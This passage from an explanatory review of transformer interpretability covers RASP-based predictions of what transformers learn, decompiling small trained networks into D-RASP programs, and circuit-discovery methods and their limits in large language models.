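Researchers already knew that many of these tasks were easy or hard, so the stronger evidence comes from experiments that changed a task to make its program shorter. Addition becomes simpler if the network writes the last digit first, because each carry then depends only on the digits just processed. With this change and labels marking matching digits, most networks trained on numbers of more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers with the longest possible carries. Writing down the running answer similarly helped networks compute parity. Zhou and colleagues claim only to predict behaviour, and do not suggest that the learned weights resemble a compiled program.

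*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) suggests that even a short program may not be easy for a large transformer to learn, because a transformer with random starting weights probably mixes many computations chaotically. Theoretical work on this question has only begun. In *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026), Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues give preliminary bounds on how much data a transformer needs to learn a C-RASP program.

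In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (October 2026), Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson compared seven theories of what transformers can do, including C-RASP and the class of "star-free" languages that B-RASP describes. They worked out whether each theory predicts "easy" or "hard" for each of 19 tasks, then ran three kinds of experiment. They trained small transformers and tested them on new inputs of the same length. They trained others on inputs of up to 32 symbols or items and tested them on up to 256. They also gave most of the tasks to five pretrained language models with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

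No theory matched all the results. C-RASP came closest in each experiment, followed by the star-free theory. The last row of the table, counted from their published results, shows how a rule that simply calls every task hard would have done:

| Prediction | Same length (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Language models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
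| Every task is hard | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP has predictive value for small transformers. For the language models, it was less accurate than predicting failure on every task, because they solved only two of the 17 tasks at the longest inputs tested.

C-RASP made 11 wrong predictions across the three experiments. Seven were tasks it predicted would be easy but the networks failed, and all but one of these involved brackets. The other four were lookup tasks it predicted would be hard but the networks managed. C-RASP can only count and cannot look something up by its content. In one of these lookup tasks, the network must find the previous occurrence of the current symbol and report what followed it. Small transformers learned this task, and 5 of 27 combinations of model size and position encoding also handled the longer inputs. Altabaa and colleagues proved that on certain lookup tasks a C-RASP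 program must grow exponentially with the size of the task, while a single softmax head needs only linear growth. B-RASP's single-position attention has the opposite weakness, and the star-free theory wrongly predicts that transformers cannot learn to tell whether most symbols in a string are 1s.

Some predictions may also be right for the wrong reason. C-RASP and the star-free theory both predict that parity is hard because their programs cannot express it. But on strings of eight symbols, with 65,536 training examples, the networks classified only 50% to 59% of the training examples correctly. A transformer can represent parity at that length, so the obstacle was training. Networks can also fail on a task that C-RASP can express. C-RASP has a short program for balanced brackets of unlimited depth, but only one of the 27 combinations produced a network that worked on all the longer inputs,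 and only in one of five training runs.

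## Recovering programs from trained transformers, compared with finding circuits

One of Weiss and colleagues' transformers learned to reverse strings almost perfectly, but its first layer did not follow their RASP program. Finding out what it did instead would require decompilation, which means working backwards from the weights to a program. Compilers such as Tracr only turn programs into weights. Earlier attempts at decompilation used networks built by Tracr or transformers designed to convert easily into code. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, presented a method for small transformers modelled on GPT-2 and trained in the usual way. They are not part of Yahav's group, but their method produces programs in a dialect of RASP.

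### Turning weights into a program

At each position, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream. It begins as the sum of a vector for the symbol and a vector for its position, and every attention head and feed-forward layer then adds its output. Because these contributions are added together in the same coordinates, nobody can read them separately.

The dialect, D-RASP ("Decompiled RASP"), gives each contribution its own variable. The first two are *token* and *pos*. At each position, *token* is a list with a 1 for the symbol there and a 0 for every other symbol. *pos* records the position in the same way.

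An attention head scores every pair of positions to decide how much one reads from the other. Both positions' vectors are sums of a token part and a position part, so multiplying out the score gives four terms, such as token with token and token with position. In D-RASP each term becomes a select operation:

score(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ A k(s)

Here q(i) is a variable at the reading position, k(s) is a variable at the position that might supply information, and A is a table calculated from the network's weights. When both variables are *token*, A has a row and a column for every symbol, so a person can look up how strongly one symbol attends to another. D-RASP adds the scores and applies softmax, as a real attention head does, instead of using RASP's true-or-false selectors.

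Layer normalization gets in the way of this neat separation. Before each head and feed-forward layer, the transformer subtracts the vector's mean x̄ and divides by its standard deviation σ(x). The standard deviation depends on all the contributions at once, so the sum no longer splits into independent parts. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can take the place of this division:

γ(x − x̄)/σ(x) + β → γ′(x − x̄) + β

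where γ and β are learned numbers and γ′ is the new constant. If the replacement is exact, they prove, every GPT-2-style transformer has a D-RASP program that gives the same outputs.

This program is usually far too long to read. A transformer with one layer and one head needs 13 lines, but the length grows exponentially with the number of layers, because every variable can pass through every later head and produce a new variable. Huang and colleagues therefore prune the program by causal intervention, changing part of the computation to see whether the output changes. They give each connection a gate that either lets the signal through or replaces it with a constant. Training rewards closing gates and penalizes changes to the network's output. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they first prune connections between whole heads and layers, then split the remaining ones into finer paths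 and prune again.

Finally, they tried to replace the learned tables with simple primitives, such as "the key equals the query" or "the key is one position before the query". This worked for 34% of the select operations in the published programs and 19% of the feed-forward operations, so a short program may still contain learned tables that a person has to interpret.

The most dramatic reduction came from a network with four layers of four heads that finds the most frequent symbol in a string. Its full translation has 16,201,616 lines, and pruning left three:

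1. Average *token* over all positions, which gives each symbol's share of the string.
2. Use these shares as scores for the possible answers.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities.

A one-layer network trained on the same task, with a 56-line translation, produced an equivalent program.

### Which networks they could decompile

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. The two match on an input only if they make the same prediction at every position that counted in training. They trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested both the networks and the programs on inputs of up to 150.

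| Type of task | Did the network generalize to longer inputs? | Tasks | Successfully decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language | No | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were addition, parity and copying strings with repeated symbols, the same tasks on which Zhou and colleagues' transformers had failed to generalize. The results support their conjecture linking length generalization to short programs, and also show that such programs can be found in the weights.

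The link is weaker for formal languages. The original layer normalization was essential in all five networks that generalized but could not be decompiled. One of them had learned to recognise strings without three 0s in a row, a language that Weiss and colleagues' automaton method had easily recovered from a GRU. Another had learned to recognise brackets nested up to three deep, although decompilation worked for depths of two, four and twelve. The obstacle was probably how these particular networks computed their answers, not the difficulty of the languages.

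The test is also harder to pass for networks that do not generalize, because a program has to reproduce their errors on long inputs. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were almost perfect at the training lengths and poor beyond them. When they compared outputs only at the training lengths, the method could decompile three of them. The other three gave correct answers through computations that the method still could not simplify.

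Some of the recovered programs differ from what a person might write. The sorting network outputs one number at a time, and its program looks for the smallest number larger than the current one. Weiss and colleagues' counting program produces the whole sorted list at once.

The program for brackets nested up to four deep uses the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. The marker occurs exactly once, so its share shows how much one symbol is worth. Another opening bracket is allowed if

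share of opening − share of closing < 4 × share of the marker

A DFA would have a separate state for each depth, while this program compares counts.

### How researchers find circuits

Circuit discovery treats the network as a graph, with heads and feed-forward layers as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. Researchers choose a task and collect prompts for it, each paired with a corrupted version that calls for a different answer. In a common example, the model has to complete a sentence like "After Ana and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with "Ana".

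Li and Subramani (2026) describe activation patching as the basic technique for finding circuits in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. A researcher runs the model on a normal input and a corrupted version of it, copies one component's activity from the corrupted run into the normal run, and measures how much the answer changes. Doing this for every component is slow, so newer methods use gradients to estimate all the effects at once.

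The researcher then keeps the highest-scoring edges and checks whether they are enough. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measure the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the model's preference for the correct answer over the alternative, G is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every component disabled. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it does no better than the disabled one. Researchers usually look for the smallest circuit that scores at least 0.8.

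Huang and colleagues' first round of pruning is a form of circuit discovery. Their method differs mainly in that they then translate the surviving connections into operations on sequences.

### One task described in both ways

Copying a string of unique symbols shows the difference. Suppose the input is 14, 23, 6, 9, followed by a separator. The network has already written 14 and 23, and now has to write 6. The recovered program first makes every position store the symbol directly before it:

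| Symbol at this position | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored symbol | start marker | 14 | **23** | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 |

The last position contains 23, so the program finds the position that has stored 23, which contains 6, and copies 6 to the output. Researchers had already found this two-step pattern in language models, where they call the second step an induction head. The rule works for a string of any length the network can take, as long as no symbol repeats.

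A circuit that treats each position separately cannot express this rule as briefly. The symbol to copy might be anywhere in the input, so Huang and colleagues expect standard circuit discovery to connect the output to every position, with many redundant links. A longer input would need a larger graph. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Bakalova (2026) says the main advantage over classical circuit discovery is that recovered programs are not tied to particular prompt templates or input lengths.

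This argument applies less to some circuits, such as Li and Subramani's, which consist of whole heads and feed-forward layers without separate nodes for each position. Such a circuit for copying could stay the same at every length. But it would only identify the heads involved, and a researcher would still have to work out that one finds the previous symbol and the other looks for a match.

### Matching behaviour and explaining mechanism

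An extracted automaton and a decompiled program support different claims. Weiss and colleagues' automata describe only which strings a network accepts, because L* builds them from the network's answers. Two networks that accept the same strings therefore have the same minimal DFA, even if they work in different ways.

A D-RASP program or a circuit is meant to describe how the network reaches its answers. The 90% match cannot establish that the program does this, because it also compares only outputs. Huang and colleagues provide stronger evidence by deriving the program from the weights and keeping the parts that interventions show to matter. But they also replace signals with constants and refit feed-forward layers, and each of these changes could make the program less like the original computation.

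| | Extracted automaton | D-RASP program | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers recover | States and transitions | Operations on whole sequences | Components and connections |
| Main test | Same answers as the network | Same predictions on at least 90% of inputs | Similar output when the rest of the network is disabled or replaced |
| Where it has worked | Mainly small RNNs | Small transformers, each trained on one task | Large language models, for particular tasks or prompts |

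The usual test for circuits replaces everything outside the circuit, which also changes the inputs that the circuit receives, so a high score may show only that the circuit works well with artificial inputs. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits from four discovery methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the standard score was higher for the circuit that agreed less often with the model's answers on new prompts. They restored some of the original signals in 100 selected pairs of this kind, and in 96 of them the other circuit then scored higher. Pruning a D-RASP program also replaces signals, so it may have the same problem.

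Program analysis has also influenced this debate. *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposed axioms for what counts as a mechanistic interpretation. The idea came from abstract interpretation, the theory behind analyses like Yahav's sign example. Yahav does not appear to have published a comparison of programs with circuits. The comparison described here comes mainly from Huang and colleagues.

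### What circuits reveal about large language models

Nobody has yet decompiled a large language model into RASP, and Huang and colleagues doubt that a short program could capture the whole of any such model. Circuit research has got much further with large models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a more readable "replacement model", with 30 million features in place of the neurons in the feed-forward layers. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they traced how the features influenced each other and the answer.

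One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test this in the original model, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". They also found that when the model wrote poems, features for possible rhyming words, such as "rabbit", could be active before it began the line that would end in a rhyme. Such planning features appeared in about half of the poems they examined.

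These graphs are incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say they gained satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph covers a single prompt and includes "error nodes" for whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot show why a head read from one word rather than another. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explained attention patterns through pairs of interacting features. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) presents a faster method that explains attention without a replacement model, but the method does not trace what caused the feed-forward layers to produce their signals.

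A model may use more than one mechanism for a task, even when a single circuit is found for it. Rai and colleagues created variants of four tasks by changing things like sentence structure or the number of people mentioned, then checked whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Across three models, circuits worked in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for seven. The researchers also mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. The circuit found on this mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, although the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions. A faithful circuit can therefore combine two separate mechanisms without this being apparent from its score.

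In five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, Li and Subramani found that disabling a task's own circuit, as identified by one common discovery method, reduced accuracy on average by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling other tasks' circuits. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example to the next. The circuits also depended heavily on the discovery method. Those that two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, where 1 means identical, while the first method's circuits for two *different* tasks overlapped by 0.56.

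### Programs for individual attention heads

Some researchers have tried to bring programs to larger models one component at a time. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, gave a language model examples of where an attention head reads from and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text alone. They scored each function by its overlap with the real attention weights:

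overlap = (sum of the smaller weights) / (sum of the larger weights)

For example, suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on the first word and 0.2 on the previous word, while the program puts all its weight on the first word. The smaller of the two weights on each word add up to 0.8 and the larger add up to 1.2, so the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%.

In tests on GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, a library of fewer than 1,000 programs reached a median overlap of up to 70% on simple stories. Hayes and colleagues then replaced the models' learned attention patterns with the programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing 25% of the attention heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Replacing 30% to 40% did not significantly reduce accuracy on question-answering tests.

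The accuracy result is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the best-matched heads may have little effect. In GPT-2, deleting the same heads had almost the same effect on these tests until about half were gone. Perplexity is better evidence, since the programs raised it less than deletion did in GPT-2 and Llama-3B at every level tested. Many of the programs just attend to the first word, and a substantial share of heads had an overlap below 60%.

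These programs are closer to extracted automata than to D-RASP. They predict where a head reads from, but do not explain how its weights produce that pattern. They also do not replace the learned calculation of what information the head passes on. For nearly every head in GPT-2 and TinyLlama, the best program had been written for a different head, which suggests that the library captures common patterns more than the workings of particular heads.

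### When two explanations are the same

Two networks can run the same algorithm in different parts of their architecture. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks, each with different random starting weights, to find the most frequent symbol. Pruning left seven different graphs, but all ten networks yielded the same program. Judged by their graphs alone, the networks would seem to work in several different ways.

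*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* presents a method for comparing two networks without first writing down their algorithms. It defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The method creates variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact, then checks how often a network's internal vectors resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other network. If the two networks share an algorithm, this should happen only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If it always happens, the score is 0.

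The first test used six hand-written RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, with 100 network variants of each program. Four of the programs sort the numbers and two count them. The sorting programs had an average score of 0.43 with each other but only 0.01 with the counting programs, so the method also picks up broad similarities between algorithms.

In the second test, the models had to complete a sentence with the right name. Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia family. The average score between the families was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. The method needs a circuit for each model before it can create the variants, so a mistake in finding the circuit could distort the comparison.
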